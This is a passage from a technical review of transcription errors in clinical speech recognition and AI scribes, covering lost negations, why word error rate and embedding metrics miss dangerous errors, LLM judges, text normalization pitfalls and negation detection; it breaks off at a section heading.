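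Press coverage in August added a case of a lost negation. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, draws on a Guardian report to describe a patient whose result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", which left the patient with the diagnosis. Healthwatch's own page mentions a misdiagnosis but no missing word, so the dropped word is a second-hand detail.

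Healthwatch doesn't give an error rate, and one can't be calculated from 44 volunteers. It says it is unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians who write their own notes. Nearly 90% of the people in the poll who had seen a health professional in the past year were not aware of any scribe. Many of their appointments may not have involved one, but patients who don't know about the software have less reason to check what it wrote.

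Doctors also report errors. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, found 141 who used an AI scribe. Of these, 32% said errors occurred often or always, including 14% who described significant or critical implications. More than half still rated the scribe's output as better than their standard notes. Surveys like these leave out silent errors, which neither the doctor nor the patient noticed.

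### Why the rates cannot be pooled

Atiku and colleagues reviewed 32 studies but did not average their results because the settings, designs and measures differed too much. Their own review mixes up two of the measures. Its introduction gives 71% as the share of emergency department notes with at least one error, but the same figure later appears in a list of word error rates. The difference matters because a 300-word note with one wrong word counts as a note with an error, while its word error rate is only a third of one percent. Zhou also found that measures varied in a review of 122 articles. Error studies reported the share of wrong words, the share of documents with an error or the average number of errors per document, but rarely all three.

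The share of transcripts with an error also depends on their length and the type of note. For four of the eight systems in the surgical test, each additional hundred words roughly tripled the odds of a clinically significant error. In the 2018 study, 69 of 75 draft discharge summaries had a clinically significant error, compared with 39 of 83 office notes, so a different mix of notes would have changed the overall share even with the same software.

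Counting errors per thousand words adjusts for length but doesn't make the studies comparable. The 2016 drafts had 4.2 clinically significant errors per thousand words, and Dragon Medical One, a later product from the same line, had 5.4 in the surgical test. The higher rate doesn't show that dictation software has got worse, because physicians dictated their own notes in the first study, while in the second, one person read out case reports full of measurements and drug names.

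The two teams also meant different things by "clinically significant". Zhou and colleagues included an error that turned "Long-term anticoagulation should be discussed" into "Long-term she should be discussed", because the treatment was missing. O'Kane and colleagues would probably have left it out, because a reader can see that the sentence is wrong. Tran and colleagues used a third standard, counting any sound that bore on a routine primary care task or a standard history question, without judging whether losing it could hurt anyone.

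Transcribing a conversation can lose information that dictation never contains. Physicians dictate sentences meant for the record. In the visits that Tran and colleagues used, patients spoke about 43% of the words, and some of their most important answers were sounds such as "mm-hm". Physicians don't dictate these sounds, so studies of dictation cannot measure how often transcription loses them.

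## Why does word error rate miss the errors that matter most?

The patient said, "It looks a little red and tender, but I don't see that larger circular ..." Two faulty transcripts of this fifteen-word sentence show the problem.

| Transcript | Words lost | Word error rate | Clinical meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It looks a little red and tender, but I see that larger circular rash" | "don't" | 1/15 = 6.7% | Reversed |
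| "Looks a little red and tender, but I don't see larger circular rash" | "it", "that" | 2/15 = 13.3% | Unchanged |

Word error rate counts every word equally, so the harmless transcript scores twice as badly as the dangerous one. In a 1,500-word consultation, losing "don't" reverses the meaning but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate. Jiang and colleagues call this an "illusion of accuracy" in *Beyond WER*.

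*Evaluating and Improving Automatic Speech Recognition using Severity* (Whetten and Kennigton, 2023) gives a shorter example. If a recognizer turns "I love you" into "I loathe you" or "I luv you", the word error rate is 33% either way. In their recordings of simulated consultations, one recognizer changed "crystal meth" to "crystal mud", and the word error rate was only 12.5%. Writing "a multi vitamin" for "a multivitamin" gives a rate of 100%, because one substitution and one insertion make two errors in a two-word phrase.

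### Counting only medical terms

One remedy is to score only the medical vocabulary. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Its software deletes every other word from both the reference and the transcript, then computes the word error rate on what is left. A name of several words is scored as one unit, so "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" counts as entirely wrong.

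Counting only the errors in medical terms can considerably change how speech recognizers compare. Medical terms make up only 2.7% of the words in PriMock57, a public set of mock primary care consultations. MedASR, a recognizer trained on physicians' dictation, had a word error rate of 42.8% on that set, about twice that of its competitors. On medical terms alone, its error rate was 24.5%, about the same as theirs.

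In the rash sentence, though, the filter removes "don't" along with "it" and "that", so it ignores the serious error as well as the harmless ones. Both transcripts should therefore score a perfect 0%. The filter would also miss many wrong doses, because Behling left bare numbers off the list.

*Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses a related measure, the entity error rate, the share of names and special terms in the reference that the recognizer fails to get entirely right. Unlike Behling's metric, it misses drug names that the recognizer made up, such as the metformin in Jiang and colleagues' noisy transcript, because it only checks terms that appear in the reference.

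### Comparing meanings with embeddings

Other metrics try to compare meaning directly. They rely on embeddings, lists of numbers with which a language model represents words or sentences. Texts that people use in similar ways get similar lists, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

BERTScore applies this word by word. For each of the n words in the reference, it takes the similarity of the closest word in the transcript and averages the results. It then does the same in the other direction, for the m words of the transcript, and combines the two averages:

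R = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

Tobin, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing ASR Model Quality on Disordered Speech using BERTScore* that BERTScore matched speech-language pathologists' judgements better than word error rate did, partly because it penalises contractions and spelling differences less when they don't change the meaning.

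But BERTScore is also an average over words. If every surviving word in the rash sentence matches itself perfectly and each lost word's closest match has a similarity of 0.6, losing "don't" gives R = 14.6/15 and P = 1, for a score of 0.986. Losing "it" and "that" gives R = 14.2/15 and a score of 0.973. These similarities are made up, and real embeddings also shift with context, but the error that reverses the meaning again scores higher than the harmless one.

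Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, gave medical words extra weight:

score = k × BERTScore(medical words) + (1 − k) × BERTScore(all words)

Clinical BERTScore's list of medical words has about 20,000 terms plus numbers, and k = 0.4 worked best. To test the metric, 18 clinicians reviewed 149 sentences from colonoscopy videos, each with two faulty transcripts, and chose the less useful transcript. Clinical BERTScore agreed with the majority 75.9% of the time, compared with 67.2% for plain BERTScore. Both percentages are out of about 58 sentences, so the improvement is roughly five sentences.

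The test also provides little evidence about negation. A real recognizer produced one transcript of each pair, and Shor and colleagues made the other by altering or deleting a rare word of at least five letters, so they never changed "no" or "not". They did find that the metric gave too little weight to the error when "feeding vessels" became "seeding vessels", because "vessel" was on the medical list and "feeding" was not. Negations are also ordinary words that change what a medical term means, and they are the extreme case.

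### Why opposites score as similar

Language models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. For example, a rash can be "spreading" or "fading", and the rest of the sentence barely changes. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of machine translation, calls this the antonymy problem. In that study, BERTScore averaged 0.85 on translations with one critical error.

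For many purposes, users want a sentence and its negation to count as similar. Someone who searches for "rash after a tick bite" should also find the note that rules out a rash. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) describes high similarity between a sentence and its negation as reasonable, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that similarity is usually defined mainly by topic. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) retrained an embedding model on pairs of negated and paraphrased sentences. The model became far more sensitive to negation, but its score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. They also retrained BLEURT, a metric built to imitate human quality ratings. It improved similarly on negation and handled other errors nearly as well as before.

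The size of the edit also matters, because reversing a sentence's meaning usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it in new language replaces nearly every word. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured the share of distinct words that two texts have in common, which was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for faithful rewrites. In one system, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Even among small edits, a negation can score as more similar to the original than a minor rewording does. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found the same pattern in every model it tested, though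 with too few sentences for a significance test.

Embeddings may still contain some information about negation. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. In that comparison, the two best of nine configurations ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those tests used only ten pairs of each kind, all from one project. Still, they may be the better guide to speech recognition, where both harmful and harmless errors leave most of the wording intact.

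Entailment models seem better suited to the job, though they are less dependable in practice than in theory. They classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To use one as a metric, an evaluator checks whether the reference and the transcript imply each other. "I see a rash" and "I don't see a rash" should fail in both directions. One model that Frias tried separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites 83% of the time on one set of texts and 53% on another, which is close to guessing.

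### Twenty-eight metrics and two clinicians

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), published in workshop proceedings in February 2026, is the most direct test of these metrics on patients' speech. It used 42 conversations. Half were real calls in which Dora, an AI agent made by Ufonia, followed up with patients after cataract surgery, and half were mock consultations from PriMock57. Google's Chirp transcribed the real calls, and Deepgram's Nova-3 transcribed the mock consultations.

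Two clinicians independently compared 298 of the patients' utterances with the transcripts, with a few preceding turns for context. They judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition, scoring each utterance 0 for no change, 1 for a change with minimal clinical impact, or 2 for a change with significant clinical impact.

They gave the same label 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts that figure for the agreement expected by chance:

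κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.54, which implies that the clinicians would have agreed on about 54% of utterances by chance, since most errors were harmless. They disagreed mostly over whether an error had minimal impact or none. They then met and settled on a final label for each utterance.

Ellis and colleagues compared these labels with 28 metrics, some of which are shown in the table. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order (the table omits minus signs). The last column is the difference in average score between harmless and significant errors.

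| Metric | What it compares | Kendall's tau | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Runs of up to four words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Word error rate | Words | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| BERTScore | Word embeddings | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| BLEURT | Predicted human rating | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Clinical BLEURT | The same, tuned on clinical notes | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Smallest entailment model | Whether each text implies the other | 0.42 | 0.51 |

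Metrics that use a learned model of meaning did best as a group, but BERTScore barely improved on word error rate. Ellis and colleagues did not test Clinical BERTScore. The correlations somewhat understate how well the metrics did, because most utterances share the label 0. By a rough calculation, even a metric that ranked every error correctly would reach only about 0.7 on the usual version of tau.

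Two of the utterances show how the metrics go wrong. A patient with shallow breathing was asked about swollen lips and a closing throat, and answered "Not throat" before describing a feeling in the lips. The recognizer transcribed "Not throat" as "not so". A closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction, so the clinicians labelled the loss significant. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually". The recognizer wrote "it's sitting fine actually", and the clinicians saw no change in meaning.

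The word error rate was 11.8% for the transcript with the dangerous error and 33.3% for the one with the harmless error. The dangerous transcript also scored better on BERTScore (0.97 versus 0.89) and on the largest entailment model (0.97 versus 0.04). All 28 metrics wrongly ranked it above the harmless one. Ellis and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

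The sample can't show how often significant errors occur in ordinary calls, because the researchers left out every perfect transcript and deliberately added utterances with high error rates, which brought the average word error rate to 0.51. Leaving out perfect transcripts probably also made word error rate look like a worse measure of lost meaning, because it is always accurate for those transcripts, which have no wrong words and lose no meaning.

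Both clinicians were ophthalmologists, so they were better suited to judging the cataract calls than the general consultations. The researchers also deleted "um", "uh" and similar sounds before scoring the metrics, although some sounds of this kind, such as "mm-hm", can be a patient's whole answer. The deletion turned 20 of the 298 pairs into perfect matches and removed them from the comparison.

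### A language model as the judge

Ellis and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, imitate the clinicians. It received the correct and transcribed versions of a conversation, wrote out its reasoning and chose a label from 0 to 2. An optimization program called GEPA improved the prompt by testing it on a few labelled examples, having the model analyse its mistakes and propose new wording, and keeping the versions that worked best on other examples. The scoring penalized the model most for calling a significant error harmless.

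The researchers used 218 utterances to develop the prompt, 30 to choose between versions and 50 for the final test. The judge matched the final label on 45 of the 50 test utterances (90%), with a kappa of 0.816. The two clinicians' first labels matched on 94% and 80%. This comparison slightly favors the clinicians, because they had negotiated the final labels.

This is much better than any of the 28 metrics did, which makes sense because a model that can follow the doctor's question has the context to identify why "not throat" matters. But with only fifty cases, the 95% intervals are wide, from 82% to 96% for accuracy and from 0.65 to 0.93 for kappa. The result also depends on the model. With the same prompt, kappa averaged 0.79 over five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.64 for Grok 4 and 0.46 for GPT-5. These differences are stronger evidence that a judge needs rechecking when its model changes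 than that one company's models are better, because GEPA had tuned the prompt for Gemini and all three models are now old.

The prompt lists missing plans for surgery on the other eye as a minor error, an example that fits cataract patients but not many others. It also classes a change from "once a day" to "twice a day" as minor, although that doubles the dose if the phrase refers to a drug.

Six of the ten researchers work for Ufonia, which deploys the agent and would benefit from a cheap way to show that it is safe. The researchers have published the labels for the mock consultations but not for the real calls, so outsiders can check only part of the result. *Beyond WER*, a study of accented conversation, reports compatible but more modest results. The best of its 18 language models chose the same category of error as a human on 83.8% of 210 samples, and the study used it only to diagnose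 problems.

Language-model judges are also slow and expensive to run on every transcript, and their scores can change with the prompt. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, used large models to label about 12,000 pairs of texts, then trained a small model to reproduce the scores. Their scoring rule avoids the main fault of word error rate by grading each difference between transcript and reference according to whether it affects only the expression, how a listener takes the message, or the outcome. The worst error sets the score, and the others together can add less than a seventh of the scale. Many lost pronouns therefore cannot outweigh one reversed meaning, provided that the model grades the reversal correctly. On test sentences about finance, culture and other everyday subjects, the small model put 84% of pairs in the same order as the human-checked labels. Nobody has yet reported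 such a test on clinical speech.

### What word error rate is still good for

Word error rate remains useful for comparing recognizers. It needs only a reference transcript, and anyone who prepares the text in the same way gets the same number. It also tracks large improvements. In Lu and colleagues' tests on one set of recordings, it fell from 14.5% for the smallest version of Whisper to 4.7% for the largest, and their own metric also fell. Whetten and Kennington ranked five recognizers by word error rate and by several measures of severity. Whisper came first on nearly all of these measures, and PocketSphinx came last on all of them.

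On 150 single utterances, word error rate correlated at only 0.43 with medical students' ratings of severity, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 for embedding-based measures. A recognizer that makes far fewer errors will usually make fewer dangerous ones, but the number of errors in one sentence is a poor predictor of whether any of them is dangerous.

Comparisons between recognizers of similar quality can fail for the same reason:

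harmful errors = all errors × the share that are harmful

Word error rate measures only the first factor. In the surgical dictation test by O'Kane and colleagues, roughly one in 20 of Heidi's word errors was clinically significant, compared with one in 50 of Whisper's. Heidi's transcripts were therefore no safer, even though their word error rate was much lower.

Even a low word error rate means little unless evaluators also report what they removed from the text before counting errors. In *Evaluating ASR in a Clinical Context*, Hwang, Jordan and colleagues transcribed psychiatric interviews in French with Whisper and got a word error rate of 38%. Standardizing the text lowered the rate to 25%, and filtering out common words and fillers, including "oui" and "non", lowered it to 17%.

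## What does text normalization remove or change?

Pipelines often normalize the text that a model or reviewer will read, and a careless step can destroy meaning. Hwang and colleagues filtered out "oui" and "non" to compute a score. If a clinic's software did the same to the transcripts its psychiatrists read, some patients' answers would disappear. Evaluators also normalize both the transcript and the reference before they compute an error rate. This leaves the working transcript unchanged, but it can hide an earlier loss.

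### What each operation does to a sentence

The short examples here are constructed, except where they come from a named source.

Case folding converts capital letters to lowercase. "Low Mg", meaning low magnesium, becomes "low mg", where "mg" looks like milligrams. Snowball's *An English stop word list*, a list of common words for software to discard, leaves out "us" because it could be a lowercased "US", meaning the United States. In clinical notes, "US" often means ultrasound.

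Removing punctuation turns "2.5 mg" into "25 mg" if the software deletes the full stop, or "2 5 mg" if it replaces it with a space. "25 mg" is worse because it looks like a normal dose. Removing commas makes "No, pain at night" and "No pain at night" identical. *Using natural language processing and machine learning to identify breast cancer* describes a system that strips every symbol except letters and digits from doctors' progress notes. That would turn both "HER2+" and "HER2−" into "HER2", losing the sign that shows whether certain drugs are likely to work against the tumour. The system was looking for cancers that had come back, so it may not have needed the sign.

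Stop-word removal deletes very common words on the assumption that they carry little meaning, so "no rash" becomes "rash". Elastic's *Stop token filter* and OpenSearch's *Stop token filter* give the default lists for two popular search engines, and both lists contain "no" and "not". Snowball's longer list also has "nor", "don't", "haven't", "before", "after" and "below". *Stop words*, a textbook chapter, compares three general-purpose lists of 175, 571 and 1,298 words. The shortest is Snowball's, and both of the others contain all of it except ten contractions, so all three include "no" and "not". The chapter advises developers to inspect any list before using it, and mentions a survey of 52 lists that found "computer" and "cry" among the stop words.

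*Mental illness detection through harvesting social media*, a literature review, accepts stop-word removal for search and spam filtering but advises against it for summarization, translation and judging sentiment. The system in *A Novel Text-Mining Approach for Retrieving Pharmacogenomics Associations From the Literature* deletes most words of three letters or fewer but keeps "no", "not" and "nor". *Classification of clinically actionable genetic mutations in cancer patients* reports adding "may", "however" and "although" to the list of words removed as unnecessary, which turns "may cause" into "cause".

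Stemming cuts words to a shared root. The same mutation study used it to merge "mutate", "mutated" and "mutation", which is harmless when only the topic of a text matters. But in "the rash resolved" and "the rash is resolving", both verbs become "resolv", which loses the difference between a rash that has gone and one that is still there.

Number removal turns "takes 5 mg daily" into "takes mg daily", which seems absurd for medical text but can be sensible for sorting documents. Fearn, Weller and Seppi (2021), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Algorithm Performance, Vocabulary, and Run-Time in Text Classification*, tested ten cleaning operations on two tasks: judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews and guessing the year of news articles. Classifiers kept more than 99% of their original accuracy on both tasks when the researchers removed numbers. Removing stop words preserved 97% of the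 accuracy on reviews and 99% on news, and cut training time by 30% on reviews and 17% on news. These classifiers counted words and ignored their order, so they could not represent what a "not" applied to even when it was kept. The results offer little reassurance about removing words or numbers from text for a language model that writes clinical notes.

Expanding abbreviations can add a false detail. "OD" on a British prescription usually means once a day, but in an eye clinic it can mean the right eye. If software expands "1 drop OD" to "1 drop once daily", the nurse no longer sees the abbreviation and so has no prompt to check which meaning was intended.

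Filler removal deletes sounds such as "um" and can also delete a patient's "mhm", which was sometimes the whole answer in the visits Tran and colleagues studied. Software that deletes everything in brackets also removes "[inaudible]", so readers can no longer see that speech is missing.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines a compatibility form called NFKC, which replaces special versions of a character with plain ones. NFKC is useful for text from PDFs, where "fi" is sometimes a single joined character that a search for "fibrosis" would miss. But it also turns superscript digits into ordinary ones, so "10⁹" becomes "109", and splits fractions into separate characters, so "2½ tablets" becomes "21⁄2 tablets".

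### One dosage sentence, step by step

The table runs a constructed instruction through six of these operations in a typical order.

| Operation | Text afterwards | What the operation removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Take 2.5 mg once daily, but not if platelets are below 50 × 10⁹/L. | |
| Unicode compatibility folding | Take 2.5 mg once daily, but not if platelets are below 50 × 109/L. | The exponent |
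| Case folding | take 2.5 mg once daily, but not if platelets are below 50 × 109/l. | Nothing important |
| Deleting punctuation and symbols | take 25 mg once daily but not if platelets are below 50 109l | The decimal point, and what remained of the threshold |
| Removing Snowball's stop words | take 25 mg daily platelets 50 109l | The exception: "not", "if" and "below" |
| Removing words that contain digits | take mg daily platelets | The dose |
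| Stemming | take mg daili platelet | Only a plural, by this point |

The original sentence sets the limit for platelets, which help blood to clot, at 50 billion per litre. The first operation changes "10⁹" to "109", which lowers the limit to 5,450 per litre. No patient's count would normally fall below that. A doctor would probably recognise "10⁹" in the damaged text, but a program that extracts numbers might not.

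Deleting punctuation is the most dangerous change because it can turn "Take 2.5 mg once daily" into "Take 25 mg once daily." The dose is now ten times larger, but nothing in the sentence suggests that it changed. After the later normalization steps, a person could see that something had gone wrong with the text, but a classifier or search index still processes it without raising an error.

Language models can process ordinary prose, so a developer who uses one has little reason to run the whole normalization sequence. Text can still lose information if someone reuses an old cleaning script, or if an earlier stage of the pipeline folds characters or strips symbols.

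### From spoken forms to written ones

Inverse text normalization adds formatting rather than removing it, for example by writing "six point five" as "6.5". *NeMo Inverse Text Normalization* (Zhang, Bakhturina and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source NVIDIA tool that does this with handwritten rules.

The tool works in two stages. Given "on may third we paid one hundred and twenty three dollars", it first labels "may third" as a date and the sum as money. It then writes each in its usual form: "on may 3 we paid $123". Several rules can fit the same words, so each match has a cost, and the tool picks the reading with the lowest total. The cost of a match, w, is more than 1 and at most 2, which gives

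w₁ + w₂ > 2 ≥ w

Reading "twenty three" as one number therefore always costs less than reading it as two, and the tool writes "23" rather than "20 3".

*A Chat About Boring Problems* (Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, 2023) defines an unrecoverable error as one that prevents anyone from inferring the original text. Its example of a catastrophic mistake is "one hundred and twenty three dollars" turning into "$23", because a reader who sees only "$23" can't tell that the original amount was $123. Reading out a date of birth as "zero three zero two two thousand one" is clumsy, but a listener can still work out the date.

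Developers kept using rules in production systems long after neural networks had taken over most language processing, because they feared these errors. A network can produce text that is, in the 2021 paper's words, "linguistically coherent but not information-preserving". Google's rule-based system, Kestrel, reached 99.9% accuracy on a standard test of the opposite task, turning written forms into spoken ones. But somebody who knows the language has to write the rules and add new ones for every format they missed. Some companies use a network to propose the text and a small set of rules to reject bad proposals, though this gives no protection where no rule applies.

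Rules can also lose information. Zhang, Bakhturina and colleagues tried a simple number converter that turned "thirty million one hundred ninety thousand" into 30191190 instead of 30190000. On a cleaned-up test set, their own tool got 99.6% of plain numbers and 96.1% of measurements exactly right. Some of the misses may only be differences in format, so these figures don't measure how often meaning was lost. Other failures come from ambiguous language. "Two pounds" can be a weight or a price, and software doesn't always pick the right meaning, even in "I paid two pounds."

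The 2023 paper tested whether a language model could replace the rules. GPT-4 and Kestrel both converted 7,551 written sentences into spoken form, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. GPT-4 made 108 errors and Kestrel made 174, but nine of GPT-4's errors were unrecoverable, compared with one of Kestrel's. For example, GPT-4 read the catalogue number "004913" as "four zero four nine one three", and Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths". The researchers concluded that language models were a realistic option because unrecoverable errors occurred in only about one sentence in a thousand.

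The figures also support a more cautious reading, because the system with fewer errors overall made more unrecoverable ones. Ten such errors are too few for a precise comparison, and the check would have missed any mistake that both systems made in the same way. GPT-4 is also an old model, and current ones may do much better.

Whisper has no separate formatting stage. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on raw transcripts from the internet, so it produces numbers, capitals and punctuation directly from the audio. This simplifies the pipeline but leaves no plain-word version to compare with the formatted one. If Whisper outputs "15 mg" for fifty micrograms, as it did for one of O'Kane and colleagues' recordings, an outsider cannot tell whether it misrecognized the words or formatted them wrongly. Microsoft's service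 produces plain text before display text, so a developer who keeps both can check which step introduced an error.

### Normalizing before counting errors

Evaluators normalize text to avoid counting differences that don't change the meaning as errors. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) gives the reference "Hactar analysed, that the answer is not forty two!" and the transcript "hactar analyzed that the answer isn't 42." The two mean the same thing, but the word error rate is 67%. It drops to 56% if the evaluator ignores capitals and punctuation, and to 0% if the evaluator also standardizes spelling, contractions and numbers.

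The researchers measured the same effect on eleven speech recognition services, using English and German lectures and audiobook recordings. They kept the transcripts the same and changed only how they processed them before scoring.

| Treatment of both texts before scoring | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 21.83% |
| Lower case | 18.15% |
| No punctuation | 15.48% |
| Lower case and no punctuation | 11.29% |
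| Also standardizing spelling, contractions and numbers | 10.16% |

More than half of the apparent errors disappeared, and about nine tenths of that drop came from ignoring capitals and punctuation. The lower figure is fairer for most purposes, since few people would call "analyzed" a recognition error. But two companies that normalize their texts differently can report very different figures for equally good transcripts.

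A normalizer applies its rules without distinguishing harmless differences from harmful ones. If it deletes every full stop, a reference with "2.5 mg" and a transcript with "25 mg" become identical, and the score shows no error. Whisper's normalizer, which many other developers have adopted, keeps a full stop that comes before a number. This is one of twelve steps that Radford and colleagues list for English. Another step deletes commas between digits, so it would still turn a dose written the continental way, "2,5 mg", into "25 mg".

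Expanding contractions increases the error rate for a lost negation. The patient's "don't" in the rash sentence becomes "do not", so a transcript without it is missing two words out of sixteen. That raises the error rate from 6.7% to 12.5%, the same as for the harmless transcript that lost "it" and "that".

The filler rule deletes "hmm", "mm", "mhm", "mmm", "uh" and "um" from both the reference and the recognizer's transcript. If a patient answers "mhm", a recognizer that misses the answer would score no worse for it. The rule also deletes "mm" when it means millimetres. Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) show in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* that the normalizer cuts "Width is 0.01 mm" to "width is 0.01", so a transcript missing the unit would still count as a perfect match.

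Radford and colleagues call their text normalization procedure an imperfect solution. They developed it by looking for cases where harmless differences raised Whisper's error rate, and they acknowledge that the rules may therefore suit Whisper's style better than that of its competitors. Normalization cut the error rate by up to half on several datasets.

### Numbers and other scripts

Kacprzak and Fraś measured how much number formatting alone can distort word error rate. They compared pairs of correct transcripts, one with numbers written as words and the other with digits. The word error rate between the two was 1.0% for English speeches in the European Parliament and 2.2% for a set of Polish parliamentary recordings. Converting the numbers in both versions cut the English rate to 0.3% and the Polish rate to zero, but converting them in only one version could increase the rate.

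Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. The researchers prompted Whisper to write numbers as words, which made it slightly less accurate overall. Against an English reference that also wrote numbers as words, the prompted version scored 8.38%, a little better than ordinary Whisper's 8.46%. After the researchers converted the numbers in both the output and the reference, ordinary Whisper did clearly better, scoring 7.87% against 8.36%.

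Whisper's number rules can also create errors. They turn "One hundred, two, one, one" into "10211" but "100, 2, 1, 1" into "100 2 one one", which gives a perfect transcript a word error rate of 400%. Kacprzak and Fraś's Polish normalizer converts numbers before removing punctuation, while the commas still separate them.

For languages other than English, Whisper's normalizer has only a few basic rules. One puts a space in place of every character that Unicode classes as a mark. *What is lost in Normalization?* (Manohar, Pillai and Sherly, 2024) points out that these marks include the vowel signs of Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and other languages with Indic scripts, so the rule breaks words into strings of consonants. The Hindi words "din" (day) and "dan" (donation), for instance, come out the same. Finnish keeps its dotted vowels because the software first combines each letter and its dots into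 a single character that counts as a letter.

Manohar and colleagues scored a small version of Whisper with and without this normalization. The error rate fell by 5.1 percentage points for English and 3.2 for Finnish, but by 21.9 for Hindi, 41.5 for Tamil and 152.2 for Malayalam, from a starting rate of 287.4%. Versions of the model trained for each language showed a similar pattern, including a fall of 34.1 points for Malayalam. Part of each drop is legitimate, since normalization also removes punctuation. But breaking up words also lowers the rate, because the same number of mistakes is divided by more words in the reference. Meta and the speech company AssemblyAI used the same routine to evaluate their own recognizers, so the misleadingly low error rates extend well beyond Whisper.

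### A test for safe operations

An operation loses information only when it gives two different texts the same result. If N is the operation and a and b are any two texts that could turn up in practice, it is safe for a particular job when

N(a) = N(b) only if a and b mean the same for that job

A developer can test whether normalization removes important information by running it on pairs of texts that differ in one important fact, such as "2.5 mg" and "25 mg", "rash" and "no rash", or "10⁹" and "109". If both texts in a pair come out the same, the normalization is unsafe for that use. The same test works for scoring, because an evaluator's normalizer hides an error exactly when it makes the faulty transcript identical to the reference.

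Standardizing British and American spellings is safe for almost every task, as is expanding "isn't" to "is not". Case folding is safe for most conversations but not for laboratory results that contain both "Mg" (magnesium) and "mg" (milligrams). Deleting "mhm" is fine in a lecture but unsafe in a consultation, where it may be the answer to a question. Stop-word removal is unsafe for any task that depends on negation unless the developer takes the negating words off the list. Inverse text normalization needs testing on many numbers, since it may correctly convert "twenty three dollars" to "$23" but also convert "one hundred twenty three dollars" to "$23".

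The test can find only the collisions that somebody thought to look for, so it is wise to keep the original text too. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2024), in *Beyond Levenshtein*, built a scoring program that stores each word's original form beside the normalized one, along with the name of every change. Keeping the originals made almost no difference to the score: on 349 hours of English recordings, the program gave an average word error rate of 25.7%, compared with 26.0% for Whisper's normalizer. It still ignores "um" and bracketed remarks when it counts errors, but an evaluator can switch off any rule and see which errors it had excluded. A working pipeline could store text the same way, so that a reviewer who doubts a "25 mg" could look up what the recognizer wrote before normalization.

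## How does negation get lost, and how well can software detect it?

Text normalizers and speech recognizers can both delete a "not". Negation is easy to lose because it often depends on one short word or part of a word. In "I don't see a rash", the only negation is "n't", which people tend to say quickly and run into the next word.

Medical records are full of negation because doctors reach a diagnosis partly by ruling things out. In *Translational Morphosyntax*, Cohen, Goss and colleagues counted "no", "not", "none", "denies" and "nothing" in two large samples of text. These words appeared 111 times per 10,000 words in doctors' progress notes from intensive care, but only 31 times in journal articles on mouse genetics. In one set of emergency department reports, 773 of 1,620 mentions of a symptom or illness (48%) were negated, so software that ignored negation would get nearly half of them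 wrong.

### Forms of negation

Explicit negation uses a separate word or phrase, as in "no fever" or "denies chest pain". Affixal negation is part of a word, as in "inadequate" or "afebrile" (without fever). In the intensive care notes, words with a negative prefix were about as common as the five explicit words, although many prefixed words, such as "immature", don't deny a finding.

Speech recognition software can lose a negation by dropping a word such as "no" or "not". When it loses a negative prefix, it usually writes a different real word, as when "inadequate" became "adequate" in the dictated notes that Zhou and colleagues checked. An added space can also reverse the meaning, turning "afebrile child" (no fever) into "a febrile child" (fever), which sounds nearly the same.

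Radiologists also negate findings with symbols, such as "(–) metastasis", which software that strips symbols would reduce to "metastasis". Weng, Huang and colleagues found that such shorthand made up 14% of the passages they labelled as negative in 6,000 reports from a Taiwanese hospital group (*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, 2026).

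In conversation, one person often names the symptom and another denies it. *Extracting Symptoms and their Status from Clinical Conversations* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who urinates often. The doctor asks, "At night?", and the patient says, "No, just during the day". The patient has denied nocturia, needing to urinate at night, without naming it. If the recognizer dropped "No", "just during the day" would still convey the denial, but patients don't always say more, and recognizers can drop those words too. In a labelling example from Ellis and colleagues, "it's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "it's painful".

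### How NegEx works

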